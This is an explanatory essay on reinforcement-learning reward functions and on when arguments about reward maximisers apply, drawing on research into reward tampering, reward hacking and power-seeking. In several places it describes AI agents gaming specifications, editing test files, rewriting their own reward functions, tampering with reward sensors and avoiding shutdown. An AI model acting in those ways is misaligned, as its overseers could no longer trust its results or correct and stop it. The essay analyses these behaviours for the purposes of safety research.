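# Learned and fixed reward functions as models of an agent, and when arguments about reward maximisers apply

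## Reward functions and four ways an agent can be tied to one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and the reward function is the rule that produces that number. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robots and large language models this way, and many arguments about the dangers of AI start from reinforcement learning. The usual argument is that a reward maximiser would do something harmful, such as take over its own reward signal, exploit a mistake in the reward, or resist shutdown.

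*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes an agent that moves about a small grid. One tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every reward reads as the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. According to the accompanying paper, going there is "almost by definition" the most rational course for a reinforcement learner "if one wishes to maximize rewards". This argument applies to a particular agent, such as a warehouse robot or a chatbot trained on human ratings, only if that agent is a reward maximiser, meaning that it reliably chooses reward over the task when the two conflict. Many agents collect a lot of reward without being reward maximisers.

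### States, returns and the discount factor

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can face), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can push rocks and diamonds on a grid, part of which is a goal area. A state is the position of everything on the grid, an action is a step, and the reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

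In that grid, the reward depends only on the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lets the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and treats a version without the next state as interchangeable (averaging over the possible next states gives the same expected total). Some reward functions depend on the whole history. This matters when writing down a given agent's reward, because in a Markov process the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says this property makes the state a sufficient summary of the past. A reward for entering a room for the first time lacks this property unless the state records which rooms the agent has visited.

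A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. A state can have a high value before it earns any reward, as when a diamond is one push away from the goal area and the policy will make that push. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and one always exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

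Changing the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's choice even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose the agent must choose between a single reward of 5 now and a reward of 1 now and at every later step. The stream of rewards is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 2 when γ is 0.5. An optimal policy therefore takes the stream in the first case and the single reward in the second. The two options are worth the same when γ is 0.8. Knowing that an agent maximises a particular reward function is therefore not enough to predict such a choice, and some results on power-seeking hold only when the discount factor is high enough.

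### Four things "the agent's reward function" can mean

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then put the coin elsewhere. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. Someone who asks what this agent's reward function is can get four different answers.

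The training reward is the reward that drives the updates during training: here, reward for the coin. It does its work on the agent's parameters, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make the same point about language models, which can consistently act in ways that earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. (Alex Turner's argument of 2022, that policy-gradient training will not normally produce an agent that pursues reward for its own sake, starts from here.)

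Some agents instead evaluate a function when they choose. A chess program that looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it foresees and plays towards the best one cannot choose a move without its scoring function. Deleting the reward code after training would not affect the CoinRun agent, because its network turns the screen into a button press without using that code.

The learned goal is what the trained agent pursues. Krakovna and Kramar describe it as a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours, and for simplicity they treat it as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training, so both belong to what they call the training-compatible goal set. The agent's run past the coin suggests that it had learned something closer to "reach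 the end of the level".

Finally, an attributed reward is a function that an observer assigns to an agent to describe its behaviour. Someone who watches the agent play a few levels may write down "reward for the end of the level" and correctly predict the next run without knowing anything about the network's internals. The same formula can also describe a learned goal, but calling it one adds the claim that something inside the agent represents the end of the level and steers its choices, and that claim needs separate evidence. An observer can easily find a reward that fits an agent's behaviour, because every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere.

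### "Fixed" and "learned"

Each of the four can be fixed or learned, but the words change their sense from one to the next.

| Meaning | What "fixed" means | What "learned" means |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The rule stays the same throughout the agent's training | A separate process fits the rule to data, before or during the agent's training |
| Function evaluated at the moment of choice | The agent scores its options by the same rule whatever happens | The agent revises the rule, or its estimate of the rule, as feedback arrives |
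| Learned goal | Training has ended and the goal no longer shifts | Training shaped the goal, and nobody wrote it down |
| Attributed reward | The observer keeps one function for all situations | The observer infers the function from recorded behaviour |

Most of the confusion comes from the term "learned reward", which covers three separate processes. Engineers can fit a reward model to human choices, such as judgements about which of two answers is better, and use its scores to train or steer an agent. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) observe that most earlier work treats reward as "given and immutable". They instead adjusted a reward function over the lifetimes of many agents, so that each new agent trained on it would do better at the actual task. In CoinRun, only the agent learned, and it came out of training with a goal that no designer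 had chosen.

A reward function can be both learned and fixed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) propose that designers train a reward function on examples ahead of time and then hold it fixed, so that the agent cannot influence it through its own behaviour. The function can then no longer improve, and the agent may still be able to tamper with it. They also note that some sensor or set of transistors has to compute every reward, even the score in a board game, and that an agent able to act broadly enough could interfere with the hardware.

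A chatbot trained on human ratings combines several of these. Its training reward is the score from a reward model, which engineers have fitted to people's judgements and may then have frozen. The chatbot usually doesn't evaluate a reward function while it writes an answer. It may have a learned goal, and its users will attribute one to it ("it tries to please me"). Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) report in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that language models trained on human feedback frequently produce text that the learned reward function scores very highly but human raters score badly. This is evidence that the training reward matches people's judgement poorly, but it doesn't establish what the model pursues.

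### Three arguments to check against an agent

The argument from tampering concerns an agent that maximises the reward it observes, regardless of what its designers intended. Such an agent can often increase that reward by altering the process that produces it, so Everitt and colleagues argue that it will often have an instrumental goal (a means to more reward) of doing so.

Designers usually optimise a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that would express what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed that, over the set of all stochastic policies, some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return, unless one of the two reward functions is constant or both rank every policy alike.

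The power-seeking argument rests on theorems by Turner and colleagues showing that most reward functions favour actions that keep options open, such as avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar extend this to trained agents. They show that if training picks a goal at random from those that fit the training data, then under some further assumptions the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

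These arguments use "reward function" in different senses. The tampering argument requires an agent that aims to maximise its observed reward, and nothing in the CoinRun result suggests that kind of agent. The proxy argument requires a training reward and enough optimisation, whatever the agent represents internally. Its theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that a given training run will find it. The power-seeking argument requires a learned goal, which may have nothing to do with reward. It can therefore apply fully to an agent even when the tampering argument does not apply.

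### Two behaviours under the name "reward hacking"

Reports about real systems mostly use the term "reward hacking", which is too broad to show whether any one of these arguments applies. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for a range of cases. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning makes messes to clean up. A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain. A program that plays a board game tampers with the sensor that counts the score.

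Later writers have narrowed the term "reward hacking" in different ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates it with specification gaming and divides the cases into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the two terms, using "reward hacking" for exploits a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for exploits in deployment.

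To test an argument, it helps to distinguish agents that change the scoring process from agents that leave it alone. Specification gaming means getting a high score through an unintended solution to the task, without changing the scoring process. Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model games the specification if it writes the expected outputs into its program so that the unmodified tests pass, and it tampers with the reward if it edits the test file.

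*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, using "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward. Exploitation of a badly specified reward calls for a better specification, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a study of specification gaming in reasoning models, by Bondarenko and colleagues, and one by Denison and colleagues, in which language models trained on increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function in under one per cent of cases in environments held out from training. The review treats the two studies as measuring "related but distinct phenomena".

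Specification gaming is also weak evidence that an agent pursues reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, and they do not count the boat's behaviour as an example. We can explain the circling by supposing only that the agent learned a policy that scored well.

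Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming the reward function as tampering, but they do count inappropriately influencing the information it receives. By that standard, the robot that closes its eyes is tampering, although its reward function is unchanged. They also mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent that used the bug to skip a level would be gaming the specification, while one that used it to overwrite the score would be tampering.

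### The order of the checks

The checks come in a fixed order because they depend on one another. The first is whether any reward description of the agent predicts something beyond the behaviour that suggested it. If none does, arguments about reward maximisers don't apply to the agent. The second is where, if anywhere, reward enters the agent's decisions, which determines how far the argument from tampering applies and how changing the reward can change behaviour. A reward function may also contain heuristics, rules of thumb that work in familiar situations, and an agent that optimises a heuristic can behave very differently from one that follows it. The argument from power-seeking comes after these checks because it depends on the learned goal and how training selected it. For a system still in training, the remaining question is whether training favours reward-seeking or a collection of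 local heuristics. Experimenters can test a finished model for reward-seeking directly.

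## Checking that a reward description of the agent predicts something

Describing an agent as maximising a reward function is informative only if some behaviour would prove the description wrong. Without further conditions, no behaviour would, because every behaviour maximises some reward function.

### A reward that fits any policy

Take a deterministic policy π, which always chooses the same action in the same state, and define

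R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

No step can yield more than 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the return from a reward of 1 at every step. The policy π earns that amount and is therefore optimal. A policy that takes a different action from π in a state it reaches earns less.

A robot that lies on the floor and jerks its arms in a set order (left, right, right, left and so on), whatever happens around it, can be described as a perfect reward maximiser. Let the state be the step number, and let the reward R be 1 for the jerk the robot makes at each step and 0 for anything else. With γ at 0.9, the robot's return is 10, the maximum, and skipping only the third jerk would reduce it to 10 − 0.81 = 9.19. But nobody can work out what R rewards at step five without already knowing which arm the robot will move.

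The construction needs a patch if the policy can bring the whole process to an end. Suppose the tenth jerk tips the robot down a stairwell and breaks it. A robot that held back that one jerk would lose a single reward and collect all the later ones, so twitching to destruction no longer maximises R. The patch is to give no reward ever again after the first departure from π. The reward then depends on the history, and the same device covers policies that depend on the history too. (It works for one policy at a time; some sets of behaviours fit no reward function.)

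Unlike a reward of zero everywhere, R makes the twitching the only optimal behaviour, and yet it forecasts nothing.

A robot that maximises the number of jerks it will ever make has a reason to guard its battery and keep people away from its switch. The robot that jerks in a set order has no such reason, and it stops if someone unplugs it. Both could make the same jerks until somebody reached for the plug, so a reward description is useful only if it distinguishes them before then.

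### The argument from coherence

A popular argument for the view that capable agents must be maximisers in a more substantial sense is that an agent which does not maximise expected utility (the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) can lose things it values for nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. It will pay a little to swap its apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to get the apple back. According to the argument, capable agents would avoid such losses, so they will be "coherent", meaning that they maximise expected utility, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous.

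Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this proves too much, because whatever an agent does, some utility function over whole histories gives the resulting history the top score. The fruit trader may simply like going round in a circle. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares such a case to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, and the airline has not cheated them. If coherence allows every behaviour, including harmless twitching, danger cannot follow from coherence alone. The arguments about danger also need the agent's behaviour to be goal-directed. Shah leaves this notion intuitive, but it roughly means bringing about similar results across different situations and gathering resources on the way.

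Shah thinks that people may well build goal-directed systems. He also expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. He claims only that the argument needs a premise about what people build or what training selects. Critics answer that training which grades results would remove any tendency to go round in circles. They are probably right about many systems, but their answer is itself a premise about training.

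Grace rejects Shah's conclusion on different grounds. Coherence could make some behaviours more likely even though it rules none out, and an agent whose actions look coherent from outside may be incoherent inside. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that includes classes the user cannot attend. Some utility function ranks this sequence highest. But suppose the program prefers its user to have a gym, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then its preferences give it a reason to change. Grace compares two parked cars, one holding a contented couple and the other a couple who cannot agree where to drive. The cars look the same now, but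 she expects only the contented couple to stay put.

Grace guesses that agents that reform in this way will mostly resemble what they were before, with less conflict and waste, and so will pursue their aims more forcefully, and that few will become twitchers. She does not know how strong the pressure to reform is, and notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts adds that this pressure can change an agent from within only if roughly four conditions hold: the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. Grace's reply also depends on preferences that exist inside the agent. An attributed reward carries no information about those preferences, so her argument is of little use to someone who has only a record of behaviour.

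People also dispute whether the theorems behind the argument exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), but their theorem does not involve losses. Another result often cited here, the complete class theorem, concerns strategies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Deriving the axioms from the avoidance of losses requires arguments like the fruit trades, which rest on assumptions about how the agent trades.

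The weak point is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. They are not indifferent, because an indifferent person would then choose the egg and the dollar. Someone without a preference might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by following the rule of never taking anything worse than an option they already turned down. Defenders of the argument reply that by the second swap the earlier option is gone, so it is no reason to refuse. The rule may be irrational, but a forecast about AI systems also requires that capable systems will not follow it.

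So an agent's capability does not by itself give a reward description any content. The content has to come from restrictions on the reward.

### Restricting the reward

The attributed reward should come from a limited class of functions chosen in advance. It should be simple, which rules out a function that lists the agent's twitches and rewards each one. It should score outcomes rather than the agent's own actions, and an outcome must not include the whole history, because the reward could then score the twitches again. Most importantly, the observer should fix the reward before seeing the new data, then use it to predict behaviour in situations that were not used to fit it.

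The gym case shows why the new situations matter. "It likes agreeing to offers" and "it wants its user to have a good gym and more money, and weighs them badly" both fit all three purchases. The two descriptions make different predictions if the program is offered its existing membership at $20 a week, because only an agent that likes agreeing will accept.

Restricting rewards to outcomes leaves out goals that concern histories. For example, a pianist who wants to play a piece from beginning to end cares about more than the state of the room after the last note. A reward description that depends on the history can still pass the check if it is short and someone wrote it down beforehand.

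MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the predictive value of a utility function into a number. They measure how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues that function than by guessing at random. In their example a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, and its utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Their model allows for mistakes: the probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. For a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2, which gives exactly that 80%. The average logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the move the mouse made is then

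0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

against log ½ ≈ −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible for a single choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0.

When nobody knows the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of candidates for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The result depends heavily on the class. By their bounds, a policy gets the maximum score for any utility function that makes it the only optimal policy, so a class that includes R would give the twitching robot the maximum score.

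A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function predicts its behaviour perfectly when the sign of β is reversed. The mouse may dislike cheese and plan well, or like cheese and choose the worst actions for getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, in general, behaviour does not determine a unique split into a reward function and a planning method. They also showed that a reasonable preference for simple explanations does not pick out the true split, and that watching the agent in more environments does not help. This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast the mouse, but it is a problem for the argument that a more capable version of an agent will get more of what the agent wants, because the two accounts of the mouse then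 lead to opposite forecasts.

A reward description should also account for the agent's behaviour better than a plain description of its habits does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare two accounts of a system, as an "agent" that optimises some function or as a "device" that maps inputs to outputs. If the comparison favours short accounts, the twitching robot comes out as a device, because a program that repeats a list of jerks is shorter than one that models the world and then consults the same list. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a related method based on sparse rewards, which reward only a few states or transitions. It compares how probable a policy is among near-optimal policies for sparse rewards with how probable it is when the reward is drawn at random from all reward functions.

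Even if the agent description clearly predicts better than its rivals, that may reflect what the observer doesn't know. Someone with no idea how computers work may have no better theory of a laptop than "it is trying to annoy me". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by probing a model's internal states. The check proposed here can still work if that is true, since it only tests whether a stated description forecasts better than stated rivals. A pass is therefore always relative to the rivals chosen.

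### Probable and predictive

Shah later proposed a test for any use of the word "objective" in arguments about AI risk. The notion should be probable, meaning that there is good reason to expect the system to have an objective in that sense. It should also be predictive, meaning that knowing the objective tells us how the system will behave in novel situations. He applied the test to large neural networks and found no notion that clearly met both conditions. In the terms used here, his verdicts were these:

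| What "objective" refers to | Probable | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward | Yes | No |
| A learned goal, strictly: an internal measure by which the network scores outcomes as it searches for a plan | No | Yes |
| A learned goal, loosely: the network does something like pursuing an aim | Yes | No |
| An attributed reward that fits behaviour in all situations, however contrived | Yes | No |
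| An attributed reward that fits behaviour in all situations and is simple | No | Yes |
| An attributed reward that fits behaviour in training | Yes | No |

"No" in the middle column means that Shah saw no strong argument for expecting such an objective, which is weaker than saying that networks don't have one. An attributed reward that fits the agent's training behaviour fails to predict its behaviour elsewhere, because many reward functions fit the same training behaviour but disagree in other situations, as in CoinRun.

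One objection is that people's goals would fail the test too, yet we predict people by their goals all the time. Shah answered that when we describe people by their goals, we assume limits we don't state. Someone who wants a promotion will probably work late, but nobody concludes that they will sacrifice everything else to get it. We also have long experience of other people and of being human ourselves. The arguments about AI often depend on a goal without such limits, which the agent pursues no matter what it must sacrifice.

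His verdicts concern what one can say in advance about future networks. But a reader with a particular agent can test the simple reward attributed to it by writing the reward down, putting the agent in new situations and counting how often the reward correctly predicts what it does. If no reward passes this test, the reader can still forecast the agent's behaviour without one. Shah suggests saying what the agent tended to do in training, what one expects it to do in the new situation, and why.

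### How the check goes wrong

When a reward description fails to predict behaviour, it is usually because the observer keeps changing the reward to fit the data. Suppose an observer says that a warehouse robot maximises parcels delivered. The robot stops for an hour in an empty aisle, and the observer adds that it also values avoiding wear. It then takes a long route with a full battery, and the observer adds that it likes the north corridor. Each version fits everything so far, but none predicted what the robot did next. The observer may amend the reward, but each amendment creates a new description, and the behaviour that prompted it can't count as something the new description predicted.

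The observer sometimes has no need to amend the reward function because it was too detailed from the start, with a separate term for each aisle, hour and load. Such a function may predict the agent's behaviour very well on familiar routes, where it amounts to the policy rewritten as numbers, but predict nothing about what the agent will do in a new aisle.

A subtler mistake is to test the description only where every rival description makes the same prediction. Correctly forecasting a thousand deliveries on ordinary days does not distinguish a robot that maximises deliveries from one that follows a trained routine, because both would make those deliveries. Their behaviour might differ when an aisle is blocked, if the routine contains no detour.

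Before applying an argument about reward maximisers, then, it is worth asking the following of the reward description:

- What could the agent do, in a situation it has not yet met, that would show the description to be wrong?
- Did anyone write the function down before the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and has it changed since?
- Does it score outcomes, or the agent's own moves one by one?
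- Is it much shorter than a list of what the agent does in each situation?
- Does it forecast better than "the agent will go on doing what it has been doing"?
- Has anyone tested it in the kind of situation the argument is about? For an argument about shutdown, that means one in which the agent could prevent its own shutdown, at some cost to its usual routine.

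## Finding where reward enters the agent's decisions

Predicting an agent's behaviour with a reward function doesn't establish what the reward does inside the agent. To find out, one can trace the reward from its source and check whether the agent uses it, or an estimate of it, to choose actions.

Take a robot that tidies an office. A supervisor presses a button on the wall whenever the robot drops a piece of rubbish into the bin, and each press sends the robot a reward of 1. The robot can reach the button too. Suppose it needs five steps to find and bin a piece of rubbish, while the button is two steps away and the robot could then press it at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, binning rubbish for ever is worth

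0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 1.6,

and pressing the button for ever is worth

0.9² / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1.

The best policy for collecting the signal is therefore to leave the rubbish where it is. Whether the robot does so depends on how it chooses its actions, which engineers could design in at least four ways.

### Four ways to build the robot

The robot is a signal planner if it has a model of the world that predicts the results of each sequence of actions, including the reward sent down the wire, and it picks the plan with the highest predicted total reward. Once its model includes the fact that pressing the button sends a reward no matter who presses it, the robot predicts a total of 8.1 for pressing and 1.6 for tidying, so it goes to the button. It could learn this by watching the supervisor, without ever having pressed the button itself. If its model connects reward only with rubbish landing in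 the bin, it predicts no reward from pressing and keeps tidying, but a better model would send it to the button.

A stored-function planner has the same kind of world model but scores the predicted futures itself, with a rule held in its memory: 1 for each piece of rubbish that goes into the bin. A future spent at the wall pressing the button contains no newly binned rubbish, so it scores 0. This robot may know exactly how the button works and still have no use for it. It could game its rule, for instance by tipping out the bin and filling it again. And if the engineers had stored the rule "1 whenever the button goes down", it would head for the wall just as the signal planner does. (In the usual version the present rule also scores plans that would alter the rule, which matters for the argument from tampering.)

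Few planners can look ahead to the end of a task. A value planner looks a few steps ahead and then relies on a learned value function for the rest. MuZero, the game-playing program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe, works like this. For a line of play l steps long it computes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹r_l + γˡv,

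where each r is a predicted reward and v is the predicted value of the position at the end of the line. A neural network trained on earlier games supplies all of these numbers. A tidying robot of this kind that has never pressed the button can only extrapolate the value of standing there with a hand on it. It will probably go on binning rubbish, but that depends on how the value function generalises.

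Finally, engineers could train a policy network that turns the camera image directly into a probability for each action. This policy-gradient robot has no separate planner and no component dedicated to scoring options. The CoinRun agent worked this way.

### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that led to high reward. The simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which companies have used to train language models, is a refinement of it. After the robot has taken action a in state s and collected the return G, REINFORCE changes the network's parameters θ as follows:

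θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π_θ(a | s).

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, the gradient ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest, and α is a small step size. The return G multiplies the step, so a large positive return changes the parameters a lot to make the action more likely, a return of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

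Suppose the robot has one parameter θ and two actions, and bins the rubbish with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it bins half the time, and the gradient of the log-probability of binning is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate α = 0.1, a return of 1 after binning moves θ to 0.05 and the probability of binning to 51.2%. A return of 3 would move the probability to 53.7%. To choose its next action, the robot computes 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and samples from the result, without using the return G. If someone disconnected the button and stopped training after the return of 1, the robot would keep binning 51.2% of the time.

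Most practical versions replace G with an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, and a second network, the critic, computes the expectation. An engineer will find this value function in the code, but it only helps to compute updates, and the robot can act without it. It therefore helps to check which network the robot runs when it acts.

Reward can still affect the agent's decisions in two ways. Engineers sometimes include the last reward in the network's input, so the network can respond to it. The network may also have learned to predict reward internally and act on the prediction. The update rule neither guarantees nor prevents this.

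### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) starts from a similar robot, which a person trains by pressing a button when it puts trash in a can. Turner calls a reward maximiser a "reward optimizer", and by his definition an agent can be one without representing reward anywhere. The absence of G from the acting step therefore doesn't settle whether the agent is a reward optimizer, and Turner needs a further argument about what the updates build into the agent.

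He suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something an agent must enjoy, with "cognition-updater". While the robot carries rubbish to the bin, its network is processing rubbish, bins and grips, and the update strengthens those computations. It strengthens computations about the button or the signal only if they were already active and helped produce the action. If the robot later learns that pressing the button triggers updates, and considers pressing it, it can foresee that doing so would make it press more often. But nothing it has learned to pursue gives it a reason to want that. If it pursues tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press the button, since a robot that has trained itself to press buttons no longer tidies.

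Turner accepts that an agent could come to pursue reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this will set off my reward circuitry", the reward strengthens that thought along with the others that led them to eat, and after enough meals they may eat for the sake of the reward. He thinks people do care about reward to some degree, and expects generally intelligent agents to develop a weaker, secondary concern for it after they have come to care about other things.

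Why wouldn't the robot think "binning this will lead to reward" from the beginning, and have that thought strengthened? Turner answers that if it always works in a blue room, one could as well ask why it doesn't think "binning this will lead to a blue wall". The reply has force for a network that starts from random parameters, because nothing then favours reward over the other things that accompany success. It has less force for a language model that has read a great deal about graders and rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, and Turner himself later conceded as much. (He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward maximisers because it selects for high reward, since it selects equally for whatever always comes with reward.)

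Turner also claims that reward does not express how good an outcome is. Engineers often give a robot a small reward for moving towards the bin, to speed up its learning, although nobody values the movement for its own sake. Turner considers this the normal case. He sees a reward schedule as a tool for building certain habits into a network, and he thinks the search for a reward that would be safe to maximise is largely misdirected.

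### What the convergence theorems assume

The standard reason for expecting reinforcement learning to produce reward maximisers is a set of theorems under which certain algorithms converge to an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimate for every state and updates each entry by looking one step ahead:

V(s) ← max over actions of [R + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Suppose that a tidying robot can earn 1 at every step where it stands, and that a single reward of 100 lies twenty steps away, with a discount factor of 0.95. After enough sweeps through the table, the distant reward has worked its way back to the robot's position, where it is worth 100 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36. Staying put is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The robot must set off, whatever its earlier habits were.

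Turner observes that if real learning worked like this, it could turn anybody into a drug addict. However far away the drug was, its reward would spread back through the table until travelling to get it was the best policy. This doesn't happen because the guarantee depends on conditions that real agents never meet. Value iteration updates every state, and methods that learn from experience, such as Q-learning, need the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An office robot that did that would soon drive itself down the stairs, so engineers do not let robots explore in this way. The theorems therefore do not show that the robot will find the button, let alone prefer it.

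This is a good reply to anyone who cites the theorems as proof, but it doesn't show that a particular robot never pressed the button, and in this office the button is within reach. Suppose the policy-gradient robot knocks it by accident at one opportunity in a hundred. With the step size used above and a return of 1, the update raises the probability of a press to about 1.1%. The next press raises it again, and over a long training run pressing can become a habit. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can foresee how a press would affect it. If the agent already exists, the corresponding check is whether it encountered the exploit during training and received reward for it.

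Turner acknowledges that he describes gradient updates in everyday English and cannot be sure that the description fits. His essay also relied on examples from one kind of algorithm, although its title covered all of them. In September 2023 he added a note saying that the essay addresses the model-free policy-gradient setting, in which the agent has no world model to plan with. He had made an exception from the start for AIXI, an idealised planner that explicitly maximises reward.

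### Objections from search and planning

Critics had pointed out that the omitted algorithms include some of the most successful ones. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go trained entirely on games against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the expected result. At each turn, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have high estimated value, that the network gives high probability and that it has explored little so far. After each game, training adjusts v towards the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) and the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search.

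According to the critics, such a system plainly optimises its reward. Its tree search approaches the best play as it grows. If it ran long enough, it would reach the end of every line and score it by the rules, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. On this view, the network is a store of precomputed search results that saves time without changing what the program computes. The behaviour of these programs also fits the critics' claim. They give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, if that makes the win safer, and take risks when they are behind, because the reward counts wins and ignores the margin of victory. A program that had merely learned to favour capturing pieces would behave differently.

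Turner answered that learning to evaluate positions from a reward signal, and then searching with those evaluations, does not make the whole system aim at the signal. The system might aim at whatever correlated with winning in past games. He agrees that a search optimises reward if it scores its endpoints by the reward itself, but he does not count AlphaZero as such a search, because the network scores most of its endpoints.

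Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or close to 5 million in the minute it had for each move. A typical position allows some thirty legal moves, so searching every line just five moves deep would mean examining about 24 million positions. AlphaZero searches selectively and sees further along promising lines, but in the middle of a game few of those lines can reach checkmate or a draw, so most of the scores come from the network's estimates. Close to the end, the rules supply more of the scores, and the critics' description fits better. Schrittwieser and colleagues mention that when AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, it uses the true result from its simulator. MuZero, which has no simulator, uses the network's prediction even there.

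MuZero can also act much like a policy-gradient robot in one game and depend heavily on planning in another. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on Atari video games with 50 simulated continuations per decision, then varied that number. Performance improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. With a single simulation, which amounts to letting the policy network choose alone, MuZero still played well, and they suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. In Go, more search time helped much more, even up to 10 seconds per move, after training with about a tenth of a second.

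The critics are right about the direction in which more search pushes such a system. But we would learn little about the button even from a perfect AlphaZero. It maximises the result that the rules of the game assign to positions in its simulator, and no legal chess move alters the code that assigns it. AlphaZero is more like the stored-function planner than the signal planner, and the argument about the button applies only to a system whose model includes its own reward mechanism.

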